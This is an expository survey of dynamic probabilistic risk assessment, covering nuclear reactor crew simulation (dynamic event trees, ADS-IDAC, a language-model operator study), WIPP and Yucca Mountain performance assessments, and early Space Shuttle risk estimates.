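In a pressurised water reactor, water passes through the core at high pressure and then through thousands of thin tubes in the steam generators. A separate supply of water outside the tubes boils, and the steam drives the turbine. If a tube breaks, radioactive reactor water leaks into the lower-pressure steam side. The containment building gives little protection, because the steam pipes lead out of it and have relief valves that open to the air.

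The reactor shuts down automatically, and high-pressure pumps start replacing the lost water. The crew must then work out that a tube has broken. An ordinary pipe leak also lowers the reactor's pressure, so the best clues are a radiation alarm on the steam side and a rising water level in one steam generator. The crew closes the valves around the damaged generator, then cools the reactor through the intact generators and lowers the reactor's pressure until it is equal on both sides of the broken tube and the leak stops. If this takes too long, the damaged generator fills with water, and its relief valves may stick open.

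### Growing the tree and cutting it back

A dynamic event tree for this accident grows as DYLAM's did for the tank, except that the state now includes the crew. The simulation can branch when a valve receives a signal to open or when the crew reaches a new step in its procedure. At each branch point, the program saves the whole state, including pressures, equipment, and the crew's diagnosis and place in the procedure, and continues every branch from there. It therefore simulates the shared beginning only once, whereas crude Monte Carlo would repeat it in every run. As with the tank, the program drops branches whose probability falls below a cut-off.

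A full tree with 20 branch points and two outcomes at each has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, scenarios. If each branch point is a procedure step that the crew has a 10% chance of skipping, a probability cut-off of 1 in 10,000 keeps the 1,351 scenarios with at most three skipped steps and drops the other 1,047,225. Each dropped scenario has a probability below 1 in 50,000, but together they account for 13.3% of the total probability.

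The scenarios dropped from the tree are the ones with the most errors, where an accident is most likely. If accidents in the remaining tree account for 2% of the total probability, the full tree could give anything from 2% to 15.3%, because the dropped scenarios hold 13.3%. Reporting only the 2% hides this range, so analysts should report the dropped probability with every result.

### The tube rupture tree of 1993

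Acosta and Siu (1993), in *Dynamic event trees in accident sequence analysis*, built such a tree for a Westinghouse reactor with four steam generators, with branching possible every 30 seconds. The program described the simulated crew by its diagnosis and its plan. The crew could believe that the plant was running normally, that something unidentified was wrong, that a tube had broken or that a pipe was leaking. Its plan was the emergency procedure it was following and the step it had reached, out of 84 steps in four procedures. The crew could skip a step, linger on one or move to the wrong procedure. To some extent, it also kept its first diagnosis when the evidence favored another.

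No accepted estimates existed for the probabilities of these choices, so Acosta and Siu studied the procedures and consulted a training instructor and a human reliability specialist. They described the likelihood of each choice in words, then converted the words to numbers. "Very unlikely" became 0.1 and "very very unlikely" became 0.01. The scale has no value between 0.01 and zero, so an error that one crew in a thousand would make must be either left out of the model or given ten times its actual probability.

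Plant and crew together had about 96 million possible states at each time step, but roughly 200 scenarios represented the whole problem. The number was this small because equipment could fail only when it was called on to operate, crews mostly followed their procedures, nearly all instruments worked, and the cut-off removed much of the rest. Even 200 scenarios were too many for a personal computer of the time, so Acosta and Siu split the analysis into separate runs. One run assumed that emergency feedwater, the backup water supply to the steam generators, had already failed, and they later weighted its results by the probability of that failure.

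Splitting the analysis also means the cut-off removes fewer rare scenarios. If feedwater fails once in 1,000 demands (an invented figure), a cut-off of 1 in 100,000 in the run that assumes this failure is equivalent to 1 in 100 million for the whole tree.

Four of the runs show what happens when the crew loses its radiation alarm. All the percentages assume that a tube has already broken.

| Assumed failures | Cut-off | Cooldown succeeds | Cooldown ends too early | All end states listed |
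|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.3% | 99.4% |
| Radiation alarm | 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 3.3% | 94.3% |
| Emergency feedwater | 1 in 100,000 | 89% | Not listed | 99.6% |
| Both | 1 in 10,000 | 78% | 11.5% | 99.0% |

"Too early" means that the crew stops lowering the pressure while the reactor's pressure is still above that of the damaged generator, so the leak continues. Without the alarm, the crew diagnoses the accident later, and in the meantime the water level rises in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the reactor's pressure steady. When the level reaches 75%, the procedure for a broken tube requires the crew to stop lowering the pressure. In both runs without feedwater, histories in which a warning for loss of cooling turned red accounted for another 9% to 10% of the probability. The simulation ended there because it did not include the procedures for that warning,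 so it is unknown whether these histories would have led to an accident.

The end states listed in the second row leave 5.7% of the probability unaccounted for. It may belong to rarer end states, or the cut-off, which is 20 times coarser than in the first row, may have removed it. So some of the fall from 99% to 91% could be an artefact of the cut-off. The rise from 0.3% to 3.3% is more reliable, because a coarser cut-off can only make an outcome look rarer.

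### What the static trees had left out

Acosta and Siu compared their tree with static assessments of two American plants, Seabrook and Sequoyah, neither of which included the radiation alarm. In the simulation, losing the alarm made the damaged generator more likely to overfill, which puts its relief valves at risk. When feedwater had failed too, losing the alarm also made the crew more likely to switch off the high-pressure pumps. End states with the pumps off made up 9.7% of the probability in that run, and no listed end state had them off when the alarm worked. The relief valves and the pumps share no parts, but losing the alarm makes both less reliable. A static tree without the alarm multiplies the two failure probabilities as if the failures were unrelated.

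The static trees also allowed influence in only one direction. They included the risk to the damaged generator's valves if the crew fails to lower the pressure, but not the possibility that trouble closing off that generator delays lowering the pressure. Something similar seems to have happened in a real tube rupture at the Ginna plant in New York State.

Modelling the procedures step by step revealed a weakness in them. In one scenario, a crew that missed certain cues and followed its instructions exactly would have stayed in the same procedure until the steam generators boiled dry, unless a separate warning interrupted it. Acosta and Siu suggested repeating the checks for key symptoms at a few points. They acknowledged that a real crew would probably find a way out of the procedure on its own, which their model did not allow.

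Their estimates of risk were mostly lower than those in the static studies:

| End state after a tube rupture | Seabrook | Sequoyah | Dynamic event tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged generator overfills | 5% | 0.016% | 0.43% |
| Last-resort cooling fails | 22 in a million | 42 in a million | 0.5 in a million |

The last resort, called bleed and feed, is to release hot water from the reactor through a relief valve while pumping in cold water. Acosta and Siu attribute the lower figures to recovery actions in the procedures that the static studies may not have counted. The Sequoyah study, for example, gave no credit for bleed and feed.

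The lower figures are weak evidence that the plants were safer than their assessments suggested. The dynamic tree covered only the early part of the accident and left out support systems such as electric power. Its simple physical model also made the pressure in the damaged generator rise too slowly, so the analysis understated how often the relief valves would have to open. Acosta and Siu thought the numbers were difficult to compare directly and recommended the method as a supplement to static trees. The link through the alarm depends less on exact numbers, and an analyst could now add it to a static tree by hand.

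### Errors of commission

An error of commission is a harmful action, such as switching off pumps that the reactor needs, while an error of omission is a failure to do something necessary. Operators at Three Mile Island made an error of commission when they throttled the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, as Siu recounts, operators had disabled the signal that would have shut the reactor down automatically. At Fukushima, operators isolated Unit 1's isolation condenser, a passive system for removing heat from the core. The operators' training and the behaviour of the plant made each of these actions more likely, and Siu stresses that none were random slips.

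A static tree accounts for errors of omission by giving every safety function that needs a human action a branch for the case where nobody takes it. It has no equivalent set of branches for errors of commission, because the list of things an operator might wrongly do is almost endless. Without knowing what the operator can see and believes, an analyst has little reason to give any of these actions more than a negligible probability. Acosta and Siu noted that static assessments rarely identified risky situations in which operators turn off safety systems they need, even though operators had done this at Three Mile Island.

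A simulation can explain why a crew would take a harmful action. If the crew believes that a pipe is leaking, the model has it follow the procedure for a leaking pipe, in which the action would be sensible. The analyst then has to estimate how likely the crew is to make that misdiagnosis given what the instruments show, which is a narrower question than how likely it is to deliberately damage its own plant.

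However, departing from the procedure is not always an error. When the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its feedwater in 1985, the procedures called for bleed and feed. According to Siu, the operators held off, partly because bleed and feed would have contaminated the containment and partly because they expected to restore the feedwater in time, which they did. To represent both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, a model has to let the crew depart from the procedure without counting every departure as a failure.

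### ADS-IDAC: modelling how operators think

Acosta and Siu identified the lack of a causal model of the operators as a significant limitation. Their program supplied the context for each decision, and an expert supplied the probability. ADS-IDAC, developed at the University of Maryland and later at UCLA, is meant to generate the decision as well. ADS is the Accident Dynamics Simulator, which Hsueh and Mosleh presented in 1996 as a tool for dynamic PRA of nuclear plants. IDAC stands for "information, decision and action in a crew context". Chang and Mosleh (2007) described this crew model in a five-paper series, *Cognitive modeling and dynamic probabilistic simulation of operating crew response*.

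The operators in the model see the plant only through a simulated control panel. A physics code, RELAP5, calculates pressures, temperatures and flows, and the panel turns them into readings and alarms. If an indicator fails, the simulated crew gets the wrong picture while the physics carries on correctly. The operators then go through three stages:

- **Information.** An operator scans the panel and filters what it shows, so a reading can be available without anyone taking it in.
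- **Decision.** The operator forms a view of the situation, chooses a goal and picks a strategy for reaching it, such as following the written procedure or acting from memory. For diagnosis, the model compares the symptoms with those expected from different accidents.
- **Action.** The operator carries out the chosen steps, quickly or slowly, and may skip some or set a control differently from another operator.

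The crew has a decision maker, who assesses the plant and chooses what to do, and an action taker, who works the controls. A knowledge base holds what each operator has learned. UCLA's *ADS-IDAC Overview* describes it as covering what operators must know to assess the plant, carry out procedures and match memorised responses to the plant's apparent needs.

Pressure on the operators changes as the accident develops. *A Predictive Model of Nuclear Power Plant Crew Decision-Making and Performance* (Coyne, 2009) describes a version of ADS-IDAC in which time pressure, the amount of incoming information and how critical the plant's condition is all change during a run. Other influences, such as an operator's memory and preferred ways of solving problems, stay fixed. Acosta and Siu had included a place for stress and teamwork in their model but did not vary either one. In ADS-IDAC, a delayed action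 lets the plant get worse, which puts more pressure on the operators, and that pressure can affect what they do next.

The program turns these differences into branches. When the crew reaches a procedure step, one branch may follow a fast crew, another a slow crew and a third a crew that skips the step. Other branches cover operators who rely on remembered readings, operators who act on a belief about the plant, and equipment that fails. Coyne concluded that a fairly small number of such rules can reproduce a wide range of differences between crews. Using few rules helps limit the size of the tree, since 20 procedure steps with three branches each would give about 3.5 billion scenarios.

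### The comparison with crews at Halden

Real accidents are too rare for testing a crew model, so researchers use training simulators. The Halden Reactor Project in Norway has a research simulator of a Westinghouse plant with three steam generators. In an international study, real crews responded to difficult simulated accidents there, and analysts compared the crews' actions with the predictions of different human reliability analysis methods.

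One scenario combined a tube rupture with a break in the main steam line. The broken steam line dominated the early symptoms, the main steam valves closed automatically, and the remaining radiation indicators on the steam side failed. Acosta and Siu had found a similar situation troublesome, in which the alarm was missing and another fault hid the broken tube. In a plain tube rupture, crews normally transfer to the right procedure at step 19 of the initial procedure. In this scenario, a crew that relied on the initial procedure would transfer only at step 21, after noticing the water level in the damaged generator.

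Diaconeasa and Mosleh (2018), in *Discrete Dynamic Event Tree Uncertainty Quantification in the ADS-IDAC Dynamic PSA Software*, used ADS-IDAC to estimate the probability that a crew would fail to isolate the damaged generator. They multiplied the probabilities of all the steps from the start of high-pressure injection to the isolation and got an 87.8% chance of success, which leaves a 12.2% chance of failure, with an uncertainty range of 10.5% to 17.3%. They report that this result falls within the band from the Halden study and call the agreement good.

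It is a modest test, covering one failure in one scenario, along a path that only one of the real crews had followed. As described, the calculation also counts any departure from that path as a failure, although a crew might have isolated the generator another way. The uncertainty range is not independent evidence either, because Diaconeasa and Mosleh took the variance behind it from the spread of other methods' estimates in the same study. A few crews are also not enough to estimate a probability of this size precisely. If the true failure rate were 12%, an experiment with 14 crews would have a 17% chance of seeing no failures and an 8% chance of seeing four or more.

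Coyne had made a broader comparison nine years earlier. After calibrating the model with Halden data, Coyne predicted how crews would handle simple and complicated versions of a loss of feedwater, and compared the predictions with what Halden crews did. Coyne then changed both the plant model and the operator model, recalibrated them, and repeated the comparison. Only the first comparison tests prediction. The second shows that the model can fit the crews' behaviour once the modeler has seen it, which is useful but much easier than predicting it.

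Siu still lists realistic modelling of operators, particularly their thinking and teamwork, among the technical challenges for dynamic PRA. The Halden results support using ADS-IDAC to look for situations that could mislead a crew, but offer much less support for using it to estimate the exact probability of an error, especially in a plant or an accident that the experiments did not cover.

### Language models as the crew

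IDAC began as a model of individual operators. *Dynamic Behavior of Operating Crew in Complex Systems* extends it to errors that arise when operators interact and to how a team catches and corrects them, using a simplified steam plant as the example. Modelers still have to write the rules for how operators influence each other.

*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) replaced the hand-written rules with language models. Three copies of DeepSeek-V3.2 played the operators, each with instructions describing its knowledge, duties, rank and typical behaviour under stress. One had high authority, one passed on instructions, and one worked the controls. In each round, the program gave them plant events from the historical timeline, and they spoke in order of rank in a shared conversation. A separate copy of the model then scored the whole conversation on measures such as how long the team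 took to reach the right diagnosis and how much it suppressed dissent.

The team ran 30 simulations of Three Mile Island, each with 15 rounds of about ten minutes, and 20 of Chernobyl, each with 12 rounds of about two minutes. Eight runs produced no usable scores. A run passed only if every score fell within a range based on the historical record. For Three Mile Island, 10 of 23 usable runs passed (43.5%), and for Chernobyl, 10 of 19 did (52.6%). In the passing runs for Three Mile Island, the average delay before the right diagnosis was 134.8 minutes, compared with 138 in the real accident. In every usable run of both accidents, the scores showed complete suppression of dissent. In every usable run of Chernobyl, pressure from the top passed through all the ranks and nobody took corrective action.

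These matches are less impressive than they look, because a hidden moderator steered the operators. After each round, another language model compared their behaviour with what the real people had done at that stage. If an operator became too rational, acted too early or challenged a superior too firmly, the moderator privately told that operator how to behave in the next round. In pilot runs without the moderator, the operators found the right diagnosis much earlier than the real crew had.

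In the Three Mile Island runs, the moderator corrected the team for acting early or too rationally mostly in rounds 4 to 12, or up to about minute 120. In all 23 usable runs, the team reached the right diagnosis between minutes 130 and 140, soon after those corrections became less frequent. Xiao and colleagues regard the moderator as a stand-in for the norms and social pressures that constrain real operators. But a moderator that knows the historical course can steer a team along it, so the 135-minute figure provides little evidence of how long an unsteered team would take.

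A similar problem applies to the suppression of dissent, which Xiao and colleagues call emergent because no operator had instructions to withhold doubts. The instructions did, however, include tendencies such as deference to authority or commitment to an existing diagnosis.

They are frank about four limitations:

- The score for incorrect procedures was unstable, ranging from 0 to 100% in both accidents, and it caused all 22 failed runs. Every usable run met the other criteria, so the pass rate mostly measures how often one noisy score landed in the accepted range.
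- They used only one language model, and another might defer to authority more or less.
- Fixed rounds with one turn each cannot show people interrupting each other or a quick exchange in the last seconds before an accident.
- Nearly a quarter of the Three Mile Island runs were lost because the scoring model did not return complete results in the required format.

Xiao and colleagues hope eventually to use distributions of delays and other team behaviour as inputs to dynamic event trees. For that, the simulation would have to predict how often crews go wrong. Both test cases were disasters, so a simulation that made every team fail would have done well on them. The tube rupture at Halden would be a harder test, because several crews faced the same scenario and did not all respond in the same way. The moderator would have to be switched off, because a real prediction has no historical course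 for it to enforce.

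## Underground nuclear waste repositories

An underground nuclear waste repository has to work for thousands of years after it is sealed, and nobody can test it for that long before deciding whether to open it. American regulators have therefore had to judge two repositories mainly by simulation: the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico, which received its first waste in March 1999, and Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which never opened. Engineers call these simulations performance assessments, and Siu counts them as dynamic PRAs. One of them supported the formal decision to let WIPP operate.

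### How waste could leave the salt

WIPP takes transuranic waste, mostly clothing, tools, rags and sludge from nuclear weapons work that are contaminated with plutonium and other man-made elements heavier than uranium. The Department of Energy (DOE) places it in rooms cut into an ancient salt bed about 655 m underground. Salt creeps under pressure and should eventually close around the waste. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates the site's long-term safety, expects no release if nobody disturbs the repository. The main danger is that someone looking for oil or gas drills into it centuries from now.

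The simulation follows four routes by which a borehole could release waste:

- **Cuttings and cavings.** The drill brings up the waste it cuts through, along with material that falls in from the sides of the hole.
- **Spallings.** Gas builds up as the waste decomposes and corrodes. If its pressure exceeds 8 megapascals, about 80 times atmospheric pressure, it can blow solid waste up the hole.
- **Direct brine release.** Salty water containing dissolved waste flows to the surface for hours or days.
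- **Groundwater.** After the drillers have plugged and abandoned the hole, brine may rise into the Culebra, a layer of dolomite rock, and move sideways to the site boundary.

One program, BRAGFLO, calculates how gas and brine move through the repository. Its results feed separate programs for spallings, brine and groundwater.

The main legal limit applies to the total radioactivity released over 10,000 years. The rule converts each release to a single number:

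R = Σ (Q_i / L_i) × (1,000,000 / C)

Q_i is the amount of radioactive substance i released, L_i is the limit for that substance, and C is the total amount of transuranic waste in the repository, all in curies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Part 191* sets the limit for plutonium at 100 curies per unit of waste. The 1996 assessment assumed 4.07 million curies of waste, so a release of 407 curies of plutonium, one ten-thousandth of the total, gives R = 1, or one "EPA unit". The probability of exceeding 1 EPA unit must be below 1 in 10, and that of exceeding 10 EPA units must be below 1 in 1,000.

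Nobody can predict what people will be drilling for in 5,000 years, so the rule requires analysts to assume that deep drilling continues at its average rate over the past century and that mining has a 1% chance of occurring in each century. *Computational Structure of a Performance Assessment Involving Stochastic and Subjective Uncertainty* (Helton, 1996) gives the resulting drilling rates for WIPP. There is no drilling for the first 100 years, while the government controls the site, and very little for the next 600 years, while markers and records warn people away. After that, there are 2.94 boreholes per 1,000 years. An average future therefore has about 27 boreholes, of which five or six hit waste. The Code of Federal Regulations also allows analysts to leave out any type of event with less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring in the whole period.

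### Nested sampling

Helton, Hansen and Sallaberry, in *Conceptual structure of performance assessments for the geologic disposal of radioactive waste*, describe both repositories with the same three parts: a distribution of possible futures, a function that gives the consequences of each future, and a distribution for the constants that nobody knows exactly. Nested sampling keeps the two distributions apart by putting one loop inside another. At WIPP it worked as follows:

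1. Draw one value for each of 57 uncertain constants, such as the strength of the waste. This is the outer loop, and the uncertainty is epistemic.
2. Keep those values fixed and draw one 10,000-year future at random: when and where people drill, what each borehole hits, how the drillers plug it and when mining takes place. This is the inner loop, and the uncertainty is aleatory.
3. Calculate the total release in that future.
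4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 futures. For each size of release, record the share of futures that exceed it. The result is one exceedance curve, of the type Kaplan and Garrick plotted.
5. Return to step 1, draw new constants and produce the next curve.

An example with invented numbers shows why the loops are separate. Suppose the strength of the waste is the only uncertain constant, and the outer loop draws three equally likely values for it. Weaker waste breaks up more easily, so more of it comes up the borehole.

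| Outer draw | Chance of exceeding 0.1 units | Chance of exceeding 1 unit | Chance of exceeding 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong waste | 5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Medium waste | 20% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Weak waste | 65% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Average of the three | 30% | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Legal limit | None | 10% | 0.1% |

An analyst who merged the loops, drawing a new waste strength for every simulated future, would get only the average curve, which meets both limits. The separate curves show that the repository fails both limits by a factor of two if the waste is weak and meets them easily otherwise. Measuring the strength of the waste could therefore settle whether the repository meets the limits, but simulating more futures could not.

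Someone who has to decide today and can't learn more should use the average and put the probability of exceeding 1 unit at 7.4%. EPA's criteria also use the average, requiring at least 95% confidence that the mean curve meets the limits. That 95% covers only sampling error, which shrinks as the analyst does more runs, so the invented repository would pass with enough runs. The criteria also require DOE to display the full range of curves, which would reveal the problem with weak waste.

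The lowest probability in the rule is 1 in 1,000, far higher than the reactor accident frequencies discussed earlier, so crude Monte Carlo is practical for the inner loop. At that probability, 10,000 futures give a relative error of about 32% for one curve, and much less for the average of several hundred curves.

The physics code, BRAGFLO, was still too slow to run for every future. The 1996 assessment had 300 outer draws and 3 million futures in total. Each BRAGFLO calculation took one to two hours, so running one for every future would have taken at least 340 years on one processor. Analysts at Sandia National Laboratories instead ran it 1,800 times, six for each outer draw. They calculated releases for one or two boreholes at fixed times, then interpolated and combined the results to cover futures with many boreholes.

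### Latin hypercube sampling

The Sandia team used Latin hypercube sampling for the outer loop. To take 100 samples, the program divides each input's distribution into 100 slices of equal probability and draws one value from each slice. It then combines the values of different inputs at random, using each value in exactly one run.

A Latin hypercube sample of 100 draws always includes a value from the top 1% of each input's distribution. With 100 ordinary random draws, the chance of missing the top 1% for a given input is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so an analyst with 57 inputs would miss it for about 21 of them.

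Latin hypercube sampling can greatly reduce the number of runs. If the result were the sum of inputs with uniform distributions, 100 Latin hypercube runs would estimate its average as precisely as a million random ones. The reduction is much smaller for real models, because the effect of one input often depends on the value of another. The method covers the range of each input evenly but cannot cover all their combinations, which would number more than 10¹⁷ even if each of the 57 inputs could only be high or low.

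The draws in a Latin hypercube sample depend on one another, so the usual formula for sampling error does not apply. The Sandia team therefore ran the procedure on three separate samples of 100 and compared the three mean curves. The 95% confidence interval at each point is the average of the three means, plus or minus 4.303 × s/√3, where s is the standard deviation of those means.

EPA's criteria also require enough curves for a 95% chance that the highest one exceeds the 99th percentile. Random sampling needs about 300 curves, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5%. The three Latin hypercube samples also totaled 300, so the method did not reduce the number of runs at WIPP. Helton says it was chosen because it covers each input efficiently and had given stable results in earlier studies.

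### The 1996 results and the certification of WIPP

Helton, Anderson and colleagues report in *Summary Discussion of the 1996 Performance Assessment* that the 300 curves lay well below the legal limits and that the three samples gave nearly the same mean. Cuttings and cavings dominated the releases. Spallings added a substantial amount for some outer draws, while direct brine releases were small and often zero. In a few draws a larger amount reached the Culebra, but none of it reached the site boundary.

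Two inputs contributed most to the uncertainty in the average release. One was whether microbes would digest the waste and produce gas, which increases spallings. The other was the waste's resistance to erosion by drilling fluid, which the analysts had assumed could be anywhere from 0.05 to 10 pascals. They identified these inputs by regression on the existing runs' results, so the sensitivity analysis needed few extra calculations.

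Helton and colleagues argue against conservative assumptions, which deliberately make the results look worse than the analyst believes they are. Such assumptions are hard to choose in a complex model. For example, assuming that fluid flows easily through a borehole increases the estimated groundwater release, because more brine reaches the Culebra, but decreases the estimated spallings and direct brine releases, because gas pressure escapes before the next borehole is drilled. Their own assessment could not avoid conservatism entirely. They regard the required drilling rate as conservative, and later reviews concluded that the spallings model probably overestimated releases.

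Outside experts had been following the work for years. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences typically met project staff four times a year, and a separate group reviewed the project for New Mexico. EPA staff examined the models while the Sandia team was still building them, then directed Sandia in running additional calculations. EPA certified the site in May 1998, and DOE has to apply for recertification every five years.

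### What EPA found in 2022

The recertifications have turned up real errors. EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification* (2022) covers DOE's 2019 application, in which EPA staff objected to several inputs:

- **Borehole plugs.** A continuous plug prevents later releases through the hole. DOE had raised the share of boreholes with such plugs from 4% to 40% by counting only those in an area with potash deposits, where regulations generally require them. But WIPP is in a part of that area without economical potash, where drillers can get a waiver.
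- **Solubility.** Wrong constants in a chemical database made the dissolved concentrations of some radioactive elements about ten times too low.
- **The chemical form of plutonium.** DOE assumed an even split between two forms. EPA concluded that the more soluble one would dominate.

EPA staff reran the simulation with corrected inputs. The table gives the release that the mean curve exceeds with each probability, in EPA units.

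| Calculation | Exceeded with probability 1 in 10 | Exceeded with probability 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DOE's assessment | 0.069 | 0.75 |
| Earlier method for borehole plugs | 0.079 | 0.90 |
| Corrected solubility | 0.078 | 1.19 |
| All chemical corrections | 0.117 | 1.52 |
| Chemical corrections and plugs | 0.167 | 1.77 |
| Legal limit | 1 | 10 |

The tenfold solubility error changed the release at a probability of 1 in 10 by only 14%, because it doesn't affect the solid waste that a drill brings up. At 1 in 1,000, where brine matters more, the release rose by 58%. With all the corrections, the releases more than doubled but were still about a sixth of the limits. EPA recertified the site and told DOE not to use the 2019 assessment as a baseline without adjusting it.

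Another assumption, by contrast, overstated releases. In February 2014 an underground accident released radioactive material, and WIPP stopped taking waste for nearly three years. DOE abandoned one contaminated area, Panel 9, and decided not to install some of the planned seals. Its 2019 model treated the empty panel as full of waste and ignored the remaining seals. EPA judged this physically unrealistic but accepted it because it was conservative, and kept it in its own corrected runs. The last row of results is therefore better as evidence that WIPP meets the limits than as an estimate of what WIPP would release. Helton and colleagues had warned about this problem with conservative assumptions.

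They had also observed that analysts who lack knowledge usually err on the pessimistic side. The 2019 application is a partial counterexample, because every correction in the table raised the calculated release.

### Yucca Mountain and the limit on dose

DOE planned to bury spent reactor fuel and other high-level waste at Yucca Mountain, sealed in metal packages under drip shields. In the models, rain soaks into the mountain and seeps into the tunnels. The shields and packages corrode or crack, and water carries radioactive material down to the groundwater. The final model calculates the yearly dose to a hypothetical person who lives nearby and uses that water. A volcanic eruption could also carry waste into the air with ash.

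The limits for the Yucca Mountain repository applied to the radiation dose a person would receive. *Yucca Mountain 2008 Performance Assessment*, by Hansen, Brooks and colleagues, gives a limit of 15 millirem a year on the mean dose for the first 10,000 years. From then until a million years, regulators had proposed a limit of 350 millirem a year on the median dose. Later in 2008, EPA's final standard lowered this to 100 millirem and applied it to the mean. For comparison, Americans receive about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

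The outer loop used a Latin hypercube sample of 300 draws over 392 uncertain inputs. For each draw, the analysts averaged the dose over possible futures, including earthquakes, volcanic events and packages that fail early because of defects. They then took the mean and median of the 300 resulting curves of expected dose over time. They repeated the procedure with three independent samples in a nearly final version of the model, and the results were similar.

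Averaging over the futures hides the difference between a rare large dose and a certain small one. Kaplan and Garrick criticized multiplying probability by consequence for the same reason. Taking the median over the outer draws can hide even more. If three draws give expected doses of 1, 10 and 1,000 millirem, the median is 10 and the mean is 337.

Hansen and colleagues found that the mean and median doses met the limits, including the proposed one. Earthquake shaking contributed most of the dose in the first 20,000 years, followed by magma entering the tunnels. Both are common causes of failure. The model assumes that an earthquake strong enough to damage packages damages all of them equally, and that magma entering the repository destroys them all.

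The largest source of uncertainty in the early period was the stress at which the waste packages' metal begins to crack. Over a million years, the frequency of volcanic events and the effect of temperature on corrosion also mattered. The sensitivity analysis did not rank the frequency of earthquakes because the analysts had treated it as known, and such an analysis can rank only the inputs that are allowed to vary. *Yucca Mountain 2008 performance assessment* (2011), a follow-up on earthquake hazard, showed that the same calculation could have included the uncertainty in earthquake frequency.

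Staff at the NRC, which was responsible for licensing the site, completed their safety review in January 2015. They found that the design met the long-term safety requirements but did not recommend authorising construction, partly because DOE had not obtained the necessary land and water rights.

### Testing a forecast of 10,000 years

In *Science* in 1994, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can validate a numerical model of a natural system. Natural systems are never closed, so something outside the model may always affect them, and different models can fit the same observations. Agreement with data therefore only partially supports a model.

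EPA's rule states that proof of a repository's future performance is "not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word", and requires a "reasonable expectation" of compliance instead. Helton and colleagues rely on repeated assessments, outside review and an open account of the uncertainty. The Sandia team completed four earlier assessments of WIPP between 1989 and 1992 and used each to decide which experiments and models to improve.

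The 2022 review supports this approach as a way of finding wrong inputs. The sixfold margin also means that moderate errors in the remaining inputs would not change the verdict. Neither protects much against a route that the model leaves out, or against a future in which people drill far more than they did in the twentieth century. WIPP has been open for 27 years, equal to 0.3% of the 10,000-year forecast period, and nobody has drilled through the waste, so there is no observed release to compare with the predicted ones. The 2014 accident did not test the forecast either, because the forecast period begins only after disposal.

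### Both sites in 2026

WIPP is the only deep repository for nuclear waste operating in the United States. EPA (2025) approved two replacement panels after finding that mean releases stayed below the limits even when it adjusted DOE's model. In August 2026, DOE decided to excavate seven more panels. According to NEI Magazine, this moves the expected closure to about 2083 but does not raise the legal cap on waste volume. The next recertification application was due by 26 November 2026.

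In a dispute with DOE, New Mexico moved in late 2026 to revoke WIPP's hazardous-waste permit because 2,600 drums of radioactive waste were still at Los Alamos National Laboratory instead of the repository (WSOC-TV, *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab*). That permit is separate from EPA's certification, and WIPP continues to operate while the state drafts a new permit.

Yucca Mountain remains the designated site in federal law, but its licensing proceeding is suspended and nobody has authorised construction, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse*. The performance assessments for both sites showed compliance, so they do not explain why WIPP opened and Yucca Mountain did not. Helton and colleagues point to politics, noting that the nearby town of Carlsbad wanted WIPP, while Yucca Mountain was far more contentious.

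In July 2026, DOE announced preliminary agreements with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho for campuses that could handle nuclear fuel from manufacture to disposal. Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository 'remains dead'* quotes a DOE spokesperson who expects Congress would have to change the clause making Yucca Mountain the only permitted site. Nevada's senators have reintroduced a bill to repeal that clause.

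## Crewed spacecraft and launch vehicles

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two orbiters, along with all 14 people aboard them. Analysts can therefore compare Shuttle risk estimates with what happened, which is impossible for a waste repository. Most of the early estimates were far too low. NASA based its main Shuttle assessments on fault trees and event trees, but its researchers also used simulation because the same failure may be harmless or fatal to a crew depending on when in the flight it occurs.

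### From Apollo to Challenger

NASA experimented with fault trees and early forms of PRA in the 1960s, most notably on the Apollo programme. According to NASA (2018), people at the agency believed the risk estimates were too high, and NASA abandoned the method until after the Challenger accident. Engineers designed the Shuttle without PRA. Will Willoughby, a former head of reliability at NASA, said in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) that statistics "don't count for anything."

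*NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle* argues that the decision to drop risk analysis led to an unnecessarily risky Shuttle design and, through it, to both Shuttle accidents. This argument depends on NASA being willing to act on a bad result, which it had not done on Apollo. When a plan to launch plutonium on the Shuttle forced the agency to study the risk, it set aside a historical failure rate for solid-fuel boosters of about 1 in 40 and used a more favourable engineering judgement.

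Challenger broke apart in January 1986, on the 25th shuttle flight. The National Research Council then urged NASA to use quantitative methods such as PRA. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996) found that NASA still relied mainly on its engineers' judgement. Some officials told GAO that people distrusted PRA because they did not understand it.

### The Shuttle's changing estimates

Pearlman (2011) relays the managers' and engineers' original figures from the newspaper *Florida Today* in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) collect several of the later figures in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

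| Estimate | Flights it describes | Chance of losing the Shuttle per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | First flights | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers | First flights | About 1 in 100 |
| Contractor, 1995 (median) | Mid-1990s | 1 in 145 |
| Partial PRA, 1998 | Late 1990s | 1 in 234 |
| Full PRA, 2006 | Before the post-Columbia improvements | 1 in 67 |
| Full PRA, 2009 | After those improvements | 1 in 85 |
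| Retrospective study, 2011 | First nine flights | 1 in 9 |
| Retrospective study, 2011 | Next 16 flights | 1 in 10 |
| Retrospective study, 2011 | Last flights | 1 in 90 |

The chance of an accident in the first 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000 by the managers' estimate and 22% by the engineers'. The Challenger accident was therefore strong evidence against the managers' estimate but hardly any against the engineers'.

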